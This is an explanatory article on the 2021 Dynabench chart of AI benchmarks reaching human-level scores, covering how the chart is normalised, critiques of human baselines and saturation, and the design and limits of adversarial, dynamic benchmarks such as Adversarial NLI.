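# The 2021 Dynabench chart of AI benchmarks reaching human-level scores

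## What the chart shows and how it is computed

The Dynabench chart is a line graph of how long AI systems took to match people on six widely used tests. It is the first figure in *Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021), a paper on how researchers measure progress in natural language processing (NLP), the part of AI that deals with human language. Douwe Kiela of Facebook AI Research and 18 co-authors from there and from seven universities and institutes published the paper in June 2021 at NAACL, the conference of the North American Chapter of the Association for Computational Linguistics.

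Dynabench itself is a web platform on which people write test items meant to fool current AI models. Facebook launched it on 24 September 2020, nine months before the paper came out. The argument behind the chart was already there in words: in the launch post, Meta AI's *Introducing Dynabench* (2020), the company wrote that AI systems were reaching human level on new tests "faster and faster" and gave three durations, the longest about 18 years and the shortest about one. (Facebook AI later took the name Meta AI.)

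The chart plots performance against time. Each test has its own line, which starts at minus one, the level of the best system when the test was new, and rises towards zero, the human level. Some lines end slightly above zero. The lines for the older tests take many years to rise, while those for the newest rise almost vertically near the right-hand edge. Christopher Potts, a linguist at Stanford and one of the co-authors, showed the same six lines two months before the conference in his talk *Towards more meaningful benchmarks for natural language understanding* (Potts, 2021), on a slide headed "Benchmarks saturate faster than ever".

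A benchmark is a fixed set of test items and a scoring rule that researchers use to compare AI systems. The human baseline is researchers' measurement or estimate of how a particular group of people scored on the benchmark under particular conditions. The starting score is the best system score in the paper that introduced the benchmark. On the chart, saturation is the point at which the best system reaches the human baseline.

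The six benchmarks cover images, speech and text. Our World in Data republishes the chart's data on its page *Test scores of AI systems on various capabilities relative to human performance* and briefly describes each benchmark there.

- MNIST (1998) tests whether a system can recognise handwritten digits.
- Switchboard (1992) is a collection of recorded telephone conversations that a system has to transcribe.
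- ImageNet (2009) is a large set of pictures that a system has to sort into predefined classes according to the object they show.
- SQuAD 1.1 (2016), the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, has over 100,000 questions about Wikipedia passages, and the answer to each is a stretch of text in the passage.
- SQuAD 2.0 (2018) adds more than 50,000 questions that look answerable but are not, so that a system must also know when to abstain.
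- GLUE (2018), short for General Language Understanding Evaluation, averages the scores on nine English tasks, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another or whether a film review is favourable.

### The formula

These benchmarks have different scoring rules, so their raw scores cannot share an axis. The 2021 paper has only a caption to explain how the authors got round this. Kiela and three colleagues gave the calculation two years later in *Plotting Progress in AI*, a post on the blog of the company Contextual AI. For a system with score X,

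normalised score = (X − Human) / |Start − Human|

where Human is the human baseline and Start is the starting score. The bottom of the fraction is the gap between machines and people on the day the benchmark appeared. The top is the gap that remains. A normalised score of −0.5 therefore means that systems have closed half of the original gap. A score of +0.1 does not mean "10% better than people": it means that the system has passed the human baseline by a tenth of the original gap.

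The formula works as written only if higher scores are better. For MNIST and Switchboard, researchers usually report error rates, where lower is better. Take an invented speech test on which the first system gets 20% of words wrong and people get 5% wrong. The formula puts that system at (20 − 5)/15 = +1, and the line falls towards zero as systems improve, when it should rise. Putting a minus sign in front of every error rate fixes this, as does subtracting each one from 100 to get an accuracy. Either way, the first system scores −1. The 2023 post doesn't mention this step, but whoever made the chart must have taken it, because all six lines rise.

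### GLUE as a worked example

Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018) released the GLUE benchmark in April 2018 and tested a range of models on it. The best was a neural network trained on all nine tasks together, using ELMo, an earlier system trained on a large body of text. Its average of 70.0 out of 100 is the chart's starting score for GLUE. The researchers judged that solving GLUE was "beyond the capabilities of current models and methods".

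Nangia and Bowman (2019) added the human baseline a year later in *Human vs. Muppet*. They hired crowdworkers and gave them brief instructions and 20 practice examples for each task. Five workers labeled each of up to 500 test items per task, and their majority answers scored 87.1 on average. They called this a conservative estimate because the workers were not experts and had little training.

The original gap is thus 87.1 − 70.0 = 17.1 points, and the chart plots each GLUE score by subtracting 87.1 and dividing the result by 17.1. In the autumn of 2018, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) reported in *BERT* that Google's new language model of that name scored 80.5, against 72.8 for OpenAI's GPT. BERT's value on the chart is therefore (80.5 − 87.1)/17.1, or about −0.39. The first system to score above the human baseline was MT-DNN, a descendant of BERT. Microsoft (2019) announced its score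 of 87.6 on 6 June 2019, which gives (87.6 − 87.1)/17.1, or about +0.03.

| System | Date | GLUE score | Normalised score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best model in the GLUE paper | April 2018 | 70.0 | −1.00 |
| GPT | 2018 | 72.8 | −0.84 |
| BERT | October 2018 | 80.5 | −0.39 |
| MT-DNN, earlier version | May 2019 | 83.9 | −0.19 |
| MT-DNN, improved version | June 2019 | 87.6 | +0.03 |
| Human baseline | May 2019 | 87.1 | 0 |

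The last rise came mostly from one task, WNLI, in which a system has to work out what a pronoun refers to. Earlier systems had done no better than always giving the most common answer, which scores 65.1, while people scored 95.9. Microsoft reached 89.0 with a new method for this task. A gain of 23.9 points on one of nine equally weighted tasks adds about 2.7 points to the average, so without it MT-DNN would have scored about 84.9, still below the human-level line.

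The human baseline alone determines when a line crosses zero. The starting score only changes how far below zero the line sits before then. If GLUE started from 66.5, the score of the best model in the same paper that learned each task separately, BERT would sit at −0.32 instead of −0.39, but the line would still cross zero in June 2019. The effect of a one-point gain depends on the original gap between the starting score and the human baseline, which differs from test to test. One point on GLUE moves the line by 0.058, while one point on SQuAD 1.1, where the gap in the original paper was 35.8, moves it by 0.028.

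### How long each benchmark took

| Benchmark | Released | Reached the human baseline | Years elapsed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1998 | about 2016 | about 18 |
| Switchboard | 1992 | no year published with the chart | "several" |
| ImageNet | 2009 | about 2015 | about 6 |
| SQuAD 1.1 | 2016 | 2017 or 2018, depending on the baseline | 1 to 2 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 2018 | 2019 | under 1 |
| GLUE | 2018 | 2019 | just over 1 |

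The figures for the three older benchmarks, MNIST, ImageNet and Switchboard, are the weakest. The years for MNIST and ImageNet come from adding the durations in the launch post to the release dates, and Meta AI named neither the systems that beat the human scores nor the scores themselves. There is even less information for Switchboard. *Dynatask* (Thrush, Tirumala and colleagues, 2022), a later paper from the Dynabench team, says only that MNIST, Switchboard and ImageNet took "several years" each. The Switchboard line also cannot start at the benchmark's release, because the earliest point for any test in the data that Our World in Data republishes is from 1998, six years after the recordings came out.

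For the language benchmarks there are dated records. On SQuAD 1.1 the answer depends on which human baseline one picks, and there are at least three. The benchmark has two scoring rules: exact match counts the answers that agree word for word with a reference answer, and F1 gives part marks for overlapping words. Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, in *SQuAD*, the 2016 paper that introduced the test, reported a starting F1 of 51.0 and a human F1 of 86.8. The official leaderboard at Stanford University has a higher human F1 for the same test, 91.2, and a human exact match of 82.3. Going by the entries still on that leaderboard, the crossings fall as follows:

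- 17 November 2017 against the original paper's F1, by a system from the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence that scored 87.4;
- 3 January 2018 against the exact match score, by a Microsoft system;
- 26 September 2018 against the leaderboard's F1, by another Microsoft system, an earlier version of which had missed by 0.02 points that same month.

The Allen Institute's system is just above the zero line (+0.02) with one human baseline and clearly below it (−0.09) with another. The earliest and latest crossing dates are ten months apart, a large gap for a benchmark that took roughly one to two years to reach human level. When Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang wrote in *Know What You Don't Know* (June 2018) that systems had passed human exact match, they seem to have meant the January crossing. Thrush and colleagues wrote that SQuAD took "about a year", which is only roughly right for the earliest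 date and clearly too short for the latest.

On SQuAD 2.0, a system from a joint laboratory of the Harbin Institute of Technology and the Chinese company iFLYTEK passed both human scores on 20 March 2019, about ten months after the first leaderboard entries, though it passed the F1 score by only 0.02 points. Reaching the human score on GLUE took between 13 and 14 months, so the launch post's "about a year" is fair, but the statement by Kiela and colleagues that GLUE saturated "within a year" slightly understates the time.

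The same paper opens with the claim that passing human performance "used to take decades" and now takes "just a few years". The second half holds for all three language benchmarks, whichever baseline one uses. The first half is less exact, since the longest time Facebook gave was 18 years, for MNIST, and ImageNet, also one of the slower benchmarks on the chart, took about six.

### How the authors read it

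Kiela and colleagues thought the progress in the chart was real, and credited it to more computing power, better algorithms and benchmarks, which had given researchers a common target. But they wrote that it would be a mistake to conclude from the curves that NLP had produced models with human-like language abilities: "we are actually far from this goal". They thought the curves showed that the benchmarks were failing as measures. Systems were passing the human baseline and then getting simple examples wrong, partly because the test items contained accidental regularities that made them easier than they looked. The launch post has an example from a benchmark of questions about pictures, where the answer to "how many" is frequently "2", so a system can score well on such questions without counting.

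Potts put the chart in a part of the talk called "A golden age for NLU" (natural language understanding) and followed it with one called "A peek behind the curtain". The second part included a 2017 experiment on SQuAD in which Robin Jia and Percy Liang added one irrelevant sentence to each passage. One passage about American football came with the question of which quarterback was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII, and the correct answer was John Elway. When the added sentence mentioned a quarterback named Leland Stanford in a made-up "Champ Bowl", the model answered "Leland Stanford". The score of the best of the 16 systems compared fell from 81.1 to 39.4. Those systems had not yet reached the human baseline on the ordinary test, so the result is not quite evidence about what reaching it means.

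GLUE allows a closer test of the authors' reading, because it includes a separate set of sentence pairs for diagnosing particular weaknesses, such as the handling of negation. *SuperGLUE* (Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2019) reports that in July 2019 the best GLUE average was 88.4, above the human baseline, but performance on the diagnostic set was 0.42, on a scale where guessing scores about 0 and perfect answers score 1. People scored 0.80. The comparison somewhat favors people, because those who took the diagnostic test were NLP researchers rather than crowdworkers, but a gap that large is hard to explain by expertise alone. The models did no better than chance on some kinds of sentence.

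Wang and colleagues decided that GLUE was no longer suitable for measuring progress and replaced it with SuperGLUE, a harder benchmark of the same design. By the time the Dynabench paper came out, models had outperformed people on SuperGLUE as well. Kiela and colleagues took this as a reason to stop replacing one fixed test with another and instead continually collect new items designed to fool the best current models.

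## Whether the chart shows that progress is accelerating

The steep lines at the right-hand edge of the chart invite three conclusions, which are easy to run together:

- newer benchmarks reach the human baseline sooner than older ones did;
- the abilities of AI systems are growing faster than they used to;
- AI systems can read, see and listen as well as people.

The chart directly shows only how soon models reached the human baseline on six benchmarks. Kiela and colleagues themselves rejected the idea that the curves show human-like ability. It is harder to tell whether ability is growing faster, because a line on this chart can be steep for reasons unrelated to fast progress.

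### The starting date

Max Roser gave one such reason in an endnote to Our World in Data's *The brief history of artificial intelligence* (2022), which reuses the chart's data. He agreed that the newer lines are steeper but warned against making too much of it, because the length of a line depends partly on when researchers began to compare machines with people. If they had started testing language understanding much earlier, he pointed out, progress on it would look much slower.

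A toy case shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose that AI systems improve at some skill by five points a year, never faster and never slower. One group of researchers opens a test of the skill when the best system is 20 points below people, and systems need four years to catch up. Another group opens a test when the gap is down to five points, and systems need one year. On the chart both lines run from minus one to zero, so the newer line is four times as steep, although nothing has sped up. In general,

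slope on the chart = points gained per year / original gap

and since the chart doesn't show the original gap, a reader can't tell fast progress from a short distance.

One of GLUE's nine tasks, Recognizing Textual Entailment (RTE), is a real example. It tests whether a system can tell if one sentence follows from another. Its items come from a series of annual competitions, and the paper on the first competition was published in 2006. Wang and colleagues reported in the SuperGLUE paper that the best system had scored 86.3% on RTE by July 2019, against 93.6% for people. A line for RTE alone, drawn from the first competition, would have been about 13 years long by then and still below zero. The GLUE line, which includes RTE in its average, crossed zero in 13 to 14 months.

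The same task shows the limits of Roser's objection. When GLUE came out in 2018, its general-purpose systems scored around 56% on RTE, hardly better than guessing, so scores improved by about 30 points in little more than a year. Systems that teams built specially for the competitions may have done better than 56%. An earlier starting date would make the line much longer, but it would still rise steeply at the end.

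### Whether the newer tests started close to the human level

The toy case explains the chart only if newer tests started closer to the human baseline, and there is a decent argument that they didn't. The best starting score on GLUE was 17.1 points below the human baseline, a gap its creators thought was too large for the methods of the day to close. For SuperGLUE, they kept GLUE's two hardest tasks and received about 30 proposals for more from other researchers. They tested the suitable ones on people and on a system based on BERT, and dropped the tasks that were too easy for the system. The best starting score was 71.5 and the human baseline was 89.8, a gap of 18.3 points that Wang and colleagues expected to be challenging to close. Systems passed the human baseline within eighteen months, according to *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026), a paper on the limits of measuring AI with benchmarks.

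So the people who built these tests underestimated the pace of progress twice in a row. That counts against the suspicion that the newer tests left little room for progress from the start. It doesn't show acceleration, though, because SuperGLUE started with nearly the same gap as GLUE and lasted longer, if it took close to the full eighteen months.

The two versions of SQuAD are better evidence of acceleration. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021), from Stanford University, gives the time systems needed to pass people on each. The best F1 score rose from 67.75 to 91.22 in 25 months on SQuAD 1.1, and from 66.3 to 89.47 in 10 months on SQuAD 2.0. The gains were almost equal, at 23.5 and 23.2 points, so the size of the gap can't explain why progress was two and a half times as fast on SQuAD 2.0.

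But a one-point gain may not represent the same amount of progress on different tests, or even at different stages of the same test. The first score on SQuAD 1.1 was 51.0, set by a fairly simple statistical model in June 2016. *NewsQA* (2016), the paper that introduced a rival reading test, reports that the best published system had reached 77.8 by November, a gain of about 27 points in five months. The remaining 13 or so points to the leaderboard's human score took another 22 months. Because the pace on this one test varied almost ninefold, a comparison with SQuAD 2.0 depends heavily on which period is used. Teams also came to SQuAD 2.0 with two years of practice, since it contains the questions of SQuAD 1.1.

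The chart's two steepest lines, for SQuAD 2.0 and GLUE, cover nearly the same months of 2018 and 2019, and on both tests the decisive gains came from BERT and systems derived from it. The two lines therefore largely show the same breakthrough, and a single breakthrough is weak evidence that progress in general is accelerating. Testing for acceleration would require placing old and new systems on a common scale of ability, as the research organisation Epoch AI later did.

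### Who the humans were

The human baseline that the field adopted for ImageNet, a 5.1% error rate, is essentially one person's score. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky et al., 2014) reports that an annotator studied the 1,000 categories and then labeled 1,500 test pictures, with five guesses for each. The correct category was missing from the five guesses for 5.1% of the pictures. A second annotator labeled 258 pictures and had an error rate of 12.0%.

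Researchers at Microsoft got below the human baseline in February 2015, which fits the crossing date on the chart. They reported an error rate of 4.94% in *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (2015), but added that this did not mean machines were better than people at recognising objects in general. Much of the human error came from not knowing that a category existed, or from failing to tell apart the 120 kinds of dog in the dataset. With the second annotator as the baseline, systems would already have been ahead in 2014, when Google's GoogLeNet had an error rate of about 6%. Russakovsky and colleagues also estimated that an "optimistic" human annotator could achieve 2.4%, about half the 2015 system's error rate.

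For SQuAD 1.1, the researchers collected at least three answers to each question from crowdworkers and scored one, as the human attempt, against the others. The NewsQA researchers measured human performance on the same test by a different method and got an F1 of 80.7, about ten points below the 90.5 they attributed to the SQuAD researchers. By the NewsQA figure, the best system in November 2016 was within three points of human performance, five months after the test came out. For SQuAD 2.0, the researchers took a majority vote over an average of 4.8 answers per question. A vote reduces the effect of individual mistakes, so the human score on SQuAD 2.0 is probably a stricter standard than the one on SQuAD 1.1, yet systems reached it in less time.

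On GLUE, systems had closed most of the gap by the time Nangia and Bowman measured it. The crowdworkers they hired were at a disadvantage on some tasks. One task asks whether two Quora questions mean the same thing. Workers saw 20 examples of it, while BERT trained on 364,000. BERT scored more than 12 F1 points higher, and the researchers admitted they had struggled to write instructions that matched the official answers. On items where all five workers agreed, people's lead over BERT grew from 6.6 points to 10.2, which suggests that unclear items had lowered the human score.

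The human baseline also depended on the test-takers' expertise. On GLUE's grammar task the crowdworkers scored 66.4, while linguistics PhD students had scored 71.3 in an earlier study. Using the students' score would raise the human average across GLUE's nine tasks by about 0.5 points, to 87.6, which is what MT-DNN scored when it became the first system to beat the human baseline.

*What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Tedeschi et al., 2023) criticizes such comparisons in detail, showing that human and machine scores on SuperGLUE and SQuAD often came from different tests. On one SuperGLUE task, the human score rests on 100 items, about 3% of those that the systems had to answer. Researchers calculated the human score by majority vote on some tasks and by averaging individual scores on another. The workers who took the tests earned between $3.60 and $23.75 an hour,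 and low pay may have made them careless.

Some of the official answers were also wrong. One passage describes shower gel as a perfectly acceptable substitute for shampoo, but the official answer to whether it is bad to wash your hair with shower gel is "true". A person who reads the passage properly loses a point, while a system may reach the official answer through accidental patterns it picked up from the training data. Declerck and colleagues concluded that there was no real evidence of superhuman language ability, but that nobody had shown the opposite either.

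These problems seriously weaken the claim that AI systems matched people at reading or seeing, but they weaken the claim about timing less. When scores rise by a point or more a month, even a sizeable change to the human baseline moves the date when systems pass it by only months. If the GLUE baseline had included the linguistics students' score in its average, that date would have moved from June 2019 to early July, by which time the best system had scored 88.4.

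### Why these six benchmarks

Kiela and colleagues describe the six benchmarks only as "popular" and don't explain how they chose them. AI systems had caught up with people on all six by 2021, and choosing only such benchmarks can by itself produce the pattern on the chart. A benchmark from 2018 could be included only if systems had beaten it within three years, while one from 1998 could have taken up to 23. Even if the speed of progress had never changed, the chart would have long lines starting on the left and only short ones starting on the right, because it would leave out recent tests that systems were slower to beat.

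One such test was MathQA (2019), a set of mathematical questions in ordinary language. In 2023, Declerck and colleagues still found that people scored 87% and the best system 54.2%. On another, XTREME (2020), which tests whether systems can carry over what they learn to dozens of other languages, people were 8 points ahead. The lines for these two tests would have looked much more like the lines for older tests.

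A far larger collection gives a less tidy picture. Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues (2022), in *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence*, gathered results for 3,765 benchmarks in language and computer vision from the website Papers With Code. Only about half had results from three or more points in time. For 654 benchmarks with longer records, they traced how the best score rose over time and had a program group the resulting 1,079 curves by shape (a benchmark with several scoring rules has several curves):

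| Shape of the curve | Curves | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Steady growth | 460 | 43% |
| Early rise, then little or no improvement | 378 | 35% |
| Long standstill, then a sudden jump | 241 | 22% |

Ott and colleagues found that a sizeable share of benchmarks level off quickly, a pattern "especially marked in the recent past", which agrees with the Dynabench chart. But their curves run from the first recorded result to the best one, with no human baseline, so a curve can flatten because systems have reached the highest achievable score, because methods have stopped improving or because researchers have lost interest. They concluded that progress on individual tasks was rather unpredictable. They also estimated that their data covered only about a third of record-setting results.

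Famous tests also attract more attention than others. Among language datasets that first appeared in the collection in 2018, the most popular 22% accounted for as many papers as all the others combined. Scores will rise faster when hundreds of teams compete on a test, as with GLUE or SQuAD, than when only three have tried it, so part of the steepness on the chart may reflect growth in the number of teams competing.

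### Saturation as loss of discrimination

Reaching the human baseline is only one meaning of "saturation". *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking* (2025) counts a benchmark as saturated once any model gets 80% of it right. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) counts it as saturated when the scores of models from the same period no longer differ. This last meaning matters most to anyone comparing systems to find out which is better.

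A benchmark can still distinguish between the best systems years after they reach human level. On SQuAD 1.1, the best systems ended up 8.3 points above people in exact match, which left plenty of room to tell systems apart above the human score. A benchmark can also stop distinguishing between the leading models before they reach human level, if they all get stuck at a similar low score. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) calls this stagnation, and reserves "saturation" for cases where the models are also near the highest score the test allows. Slides for the same work (Akhtar and Reuel, 2026) give the first version of ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, as a case where a new kind of system can end stagnation. The paper leaves human baselines out of its definition of saturation because they are often missing or inconsistently measured, a point for which it cites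 Wei and colleagues (2025).

Their measure starts from the five best scores on a benchmark. They take the difference between the best and the fifth-best and divide it by its standard error, that is, by the size of difference that chance alone would typically produce. If the result is R, the saturation index is

S = exp(−R²)

which is 1 when the five scores are level and falls towards 0 as they spread out. They call saturation high from 0.7 upwards, which means that the top five lie within about 0.6 standard errors of each other. By this measure 29 of 60 widely used language benchmarks were highly saturated.

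That count depends on a debatable choice by Akhtar and colleagues, who treat a test of 10,000 items as if it had only 100, the square root, to keep huge tests from dominating. At scores around 90%, such a test counts as highly saturated if its top five scores are within about 2.5 points of each other, whereas the limit would be 0.25 points with the true number of items. When the researchers tried the true numbers, the ranking of the benchmarks hardly changed, but only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same saturation category, out of five. The index also can't distinguish a saturated benchmark from one where progress has stalled, because it uses the best score so far as a stand-in for the highest possible score.

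Of the benchmarks less than two years old, 42.9% were highly saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old, a difference that was not statistically significant. The high figure for young benchmarks doesn't show that benchmarks now saturate faster, because a snapshot like this can't measure a change in speed. If every benchmark in every decade took exactly 40 months to saturate, none of those under two years old would be saturated and all of those over five would be, even though the speed had not changed. If instead a little under half of the benchmarks in every decade saturated almost at once and most of the others took ten years or more, the snapshot would look much like the real one.

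To detect a change, one would need to know how old each benchmark was when it saturated and compare benchmarks released in different years. Akhtar and colleagues recorded each benchmark's status at only one time, and they recommend continuous records for future work. Their sample probably also understates how many old benchmarks have saturated. A benchmark could qualify through AI companies' own reports only if it appeared in at least five published between January 2022 and November 2025, and companies have little reason to keep reporting a test on which every model gets the same score.

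## The case for tests that change with the models

Kiela and colleagues criticized fixed tests because models that beat people on them still failed simple items, and because accidental patterns made the tests too easy. Researchers had already tried small sets of hard, hand-written items, each testing one skill. These sets exposed the failures, but scores on them were unstable, and the sets were often too small to show which of two models was better. Kiela and colleagues therefore wanted large numbers of new items, written by people trying to defeat the best current models.

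This way of collecting items is called adversarial data collection, and a test that grows by it in rounds is called a dynamic benchmark. Kiela and colleagues also favored dynamic benchmarks for a reason unrelated to saturation. An ordinary test measures a model's average performance, but they cared more about the worst case, which a system in a critical role must also handle.

In *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, Bowman and Dahl (2021) accepted both complaints but rejected the remedy. They wanted to repair the standard tests with broader coverage, more careful checking of the answers and more items. But by their own figures, a few thousand items are enough to detect an improvement from 80% to 81%, while detecting one from 98% to 98.1% takes about a hundred times as many. A test that stays hard can therefore detect improvements with far fewer items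 than a fixed test that is easy for strong models.

### One round

The first four tasks on Dynabench included natural language inference, which is the task of deciding what follows from a text. The system gets a context (a sentence or short passage) and a second sentence, the hypothesis. It has to decide whether the context makes the hypothesis definitely true (entailment), definitely false (contradiction) or neither (neutral). Dynabench took over its first three rounds of inference data from Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial NLI*, who worked as follows:

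1. A crowdworker gets a context and a target label, and writes a hypothesis to fit the label.
2. The model answers at once, and the worker sees how probable it considers each label. If the model is right, the worker tries again, up to five times in the first round and ten in the later ones.
3. If the model is wrong, two other people check the item. A third decides if they disagree, and the researchers discard the item if the writer and the checkers still can't be reconciled.
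4. Items that fooled the model and passed the check supply the test set. The training set also takes in items that the model got right. The researchers then train a new model on the enlarged data and start the next round against it.

In the second round, for example, one context stated that melee weapons are for hand-to-hand combat, in contrast to ranged weapons. A worker asked to contradict this wrote "Melee weapons are good for ranged and hand-to-hand combat", which the model classified as an entailment. Two of the three checkers chose contradiction and one chose neutral, so the item was added to the dataset.

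The validated model error rate is the number of model errors that other people confirmed, divided by the number of all examples collected. It fell as the models improved:

| Round | Model in the loop | Examples | Validated model error rate | Average tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | BERT | about 19,000 | 18.33% | 3.4 |
| 2 | Several versions of RoBERTa, a stronger successor of BERT | about 47,000 | 8.07% | 6.4 |
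| 3 | RoBERTa again, with more training data | about 103,000 | 8.60% | 6.4 |

The rate rose slightly in round 3 because Nie and colleagues added contexts from news, fiction and other sources. On Wikipedia contexts alone, it fell further, to 6.92%.

### The four error rates

Kiela and colleagues reported one overall rate for each of the first four tasks:

| Task | Rounds | Examples | Validated model error rate |
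|---|---|---|---|
| Natural language inference | 4 | 170,294 | 33.24% |
| Question answering | 2 | 36,406 | 33.74% |
| Sentiment (is a text positive, negative or neutral?) | 3 | 19,975 | 35.00% |
| Hate speech detection | 4 | 41,255 | 43.90% |

They took these rates as clear evidence that NLP was "far from solved", but warned against comparing them across tasks, because the interfaces and the models in the loop differed. The people writing the examples also differed. Crowdworkers wrote the inference items, while the hate speech team hired and trained analysts. The analysts also made small edits to about half of the later entries to reverse the correct label. Hate speech has the highest rate in the table, which could mean that it is the hardest task, that the analysts were better at fooling models, or that the model was weaker.

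The inference figure in the Dynabench table is higher than the overall rate of 9.52% that Nie and colleagues reported on 169,265 examples. Those appear to be nearly all of the 170,294 examples in the table, and even if the model had got all of the roughly 1,000 others wrong, the rate would have risen only to about 10%. Kiela and colleagues don't explain the difference in their main text, where they also mention that crowdworkers' success rate in the later rounds fell below one in ten. The lower figure is better documented. It still shows that untrained people could fool the best models of the day, though they failed far more often than they succeeded.

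### Unnatural questions

Kiela and colleagues conceded that people who earn a bonus for fooling a model may write odd questions. They suggested giving writers real sentences to edit, as they had done for sentiment analysis, and combining adversarial items with ordinary ones.

Two of them then helped run a large experiment on the effects, reported in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering* (Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues, 2021). The experiment took seven months and cost about $50,000, and 984 people took part. The researchers randomly assigned question writers to fool BERT, to fool another model, ELECTRA, or to write questions with no model present. All three groups worked from the same pool of Wikipedia passages for the same base pay, and those with a model to fool earned an extra 15 cents each time they fooled it.

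The researchers trained some models on ordinary questions and others on the same number of adversarial questions, then tested them all on 12 outside datasets. BERT did significantly better after ordinary training on nine of the 12, and by more than 10 points on six of those. On biomedical questions, it matched the reference answer exactly 35.1% of the time after ordinary training and 23.5% after training on adversarial questions it had answered incorrectly. On older adversarial tests, models usually did better after adversarial training, which raised RoBERTa's scores by six to nine points compared with ordinary training.

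This is evidence about training data, and a collection can be poor training material but a good test. The writers' choice of questions is more relevant to testing. In samples of 1,130 questions, 148 of the ordinary ones began with "when", compared with 50 of those that had fooled BERT. BERT was probably good at dates, so the writers learned to avoid them. Bowman and Dahl had warned that a skill the model in the loop has mastered can drop out of the test, even though the task requires it. A later model could then get worse at dates without losing many points. Kiela and colleagues' answer was to score models on all earlier rounds and on good fixed tests too, which would catch such a decline but is less simple than using a single current test.

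### Dependence on the model in the loop

Bowman and Dahl's other objection is that a new model can beat the one in the loop just by making different errors, rather than fewer. Suppose two models each get 100 out of 1,000 questions wrong, and only 10 of those questions are the same. On a test made up of the first model's 100 errors, the first model scores 0% and the second 90%, although neither is better.

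The scores in *Adversarial NLI* look much like this. After the same training, BERT scored 86.7% and RoBERTa 90.8% on MNLI, an ordinary inference test. On round 1, which people wrote against BERT, BERT scored 0% by design and RoBERTa 47.6%. On rounds 2 and 3, which people wrote against RoBERTa, the weaker BERT scored higher, by 28.9% to 25.4% and by 28.8% to 22.1%. All four of those scores are below the 33% expected from guessing, so BERT's lead means little, but the reversal suggests that the items partly target errors specific to one model.

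Kiela and colleagues' remedy was to put several different models in the loop at once. For a fourth round of inference data, they used models of two designs. They admitted that this couldn't guarantee a fair test of models that didn't exist yet.

Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, measured how much the choice of model matters. They took four existing datasets, rather than having people write new items, and removed the items that were easy for a chosen model. They repeated this with 18 models and compared the scores of all 18 on each filtered set. The ranking depended on which model was used for filtering. Most of the models scored between 80% and 90% on the full MNLI set, but none scored above 45% after filtering with the strongest model. With scores so close together, a handful of items could change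 the order.

The filter also kept a disproportionate share of items on which people disagreed about the answer. Dynabench's human checks should remove some of these, so the result applies only partly to Dynabench. In a smaller experiment on Adversarial NLI and a similar question-answering set, Phang and colleagues again found signs that the model in the loop was the most disadvantaged, though two datasets are too few to be conclusive.

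### Whether more rounds help

Kiela and colleagues expected that people would eventually expose whatever weaknesses a model had and that training would fix them. The question-answering experiment ran one round, which may be too few to test that.

In *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021) collected natural language inference data over 20 rounds. To make this affordable, they used only ten passages, with 550 new hypotheses per round. One group of workers had no model to fool, a second tried to fool a model that never changed, and a third tried to fool a model that the researchers retrained after every round. Experts separately wrote about 1,000 test items without interacting with a model.

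The model trained on ordinary data was ahead after the first four rounds. By round 20, the model trained on the third group's data scored 84.4% on the ten passages, making 26% fewer errors than the model trained on ordinary data. People scored 93.2%. But on two outside inference tests, the models from all three groups did about equally well, and no better than before the extra training.

In *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks*, Shirali, Abebe and Hardt (2022) worked out how far such gains can go in principle. They assume that researchers can always train a model with an error rate of at most ε on the current data, and that people find all of its errors. Each new round combines the original data with the errors of every model so far, and at the end a vote among the models decides each final answer.

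Suppose ε is 5% and the original data are representative. The first model gets 5% of all items wrong. The next round's data are half original items and half those errors. The second model gets at most 5% of this mixture wrong, so it can repeat at most 10% of the first model's errors, or 0.5% of all items. The same reasoning limits how often a third model shares an error with either of the others. A majority vote of the three models is wrong only when at least two of them are wrong, so its error is on the order of ε² instead of ε.

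After that, further rounds may not reduce the error. Shirali and colleagues proved that in some cases it never falls below ε²/8, however many rounds are run, because later models can fail on items that earlier ones got right. Wrong labels make this worse. No model can learn random labels, so items with such labels keep turning up as errors and come to fill a substantial part of the data. A more elaborate scheme with nine rounds reduces the error to the order of ε³, but it requires much more organisation.

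The researchers also simulated the process on a set of pictures and a set of inference items, because a proof that bad cases exist doesn't show that they are common. In both simulations, the average error levelled off above zero, although a perfect score was possible. The 20-round experiment doesn't contradict this. Wallace and colleagues found gains well after round three, but they stopped at 20 because scores were beginning to level off. Both studies were about whether changing tests lead to better models. For measuring progress, it matters more whether such tests rank models correctly, and neither study settles that.

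### Cost and lifespan

Kiela and colleagues estimated that each Adversarial NLI example cost about $1.00 on average to write and check, compared with $0.50 and $0.64 for two ordinary inference datasets. They expected the cost to rise as models became harder to fool, but thought it might be "a bargain" if the tests lasted longer. At those prices, an adversarial test has to stay useful about 1.6 to 2 times as long as an ordinary one of the same size to cost no more per year of use.

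Adversarial NLI passed that mark easily. The best model in the original paper scored 55.1% on the three rounds together and 48.3% on the third. In 2020 OpenAI's GPT-3, given a few examples in its prompt, scored barely above chance. *Lost in Inference* (Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues, 2024) tested six models from the Llama 3.1 and Mistral families, and none exceeded 70% on the third round. That was five years after the test came out, whereas systems reached the human baseline on GLUE in little more than a year.

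There are reasons to discount this. The 70% figure doesn't show how well current models do, because Madaan and colleagues tested base models, which have not had the later training that turns a language model into an assistant, and the models of 2026 are far stronger. Few teams were trying, either. Madaan and colleagues found an inference score for only one major language-model release, GPT-3's.

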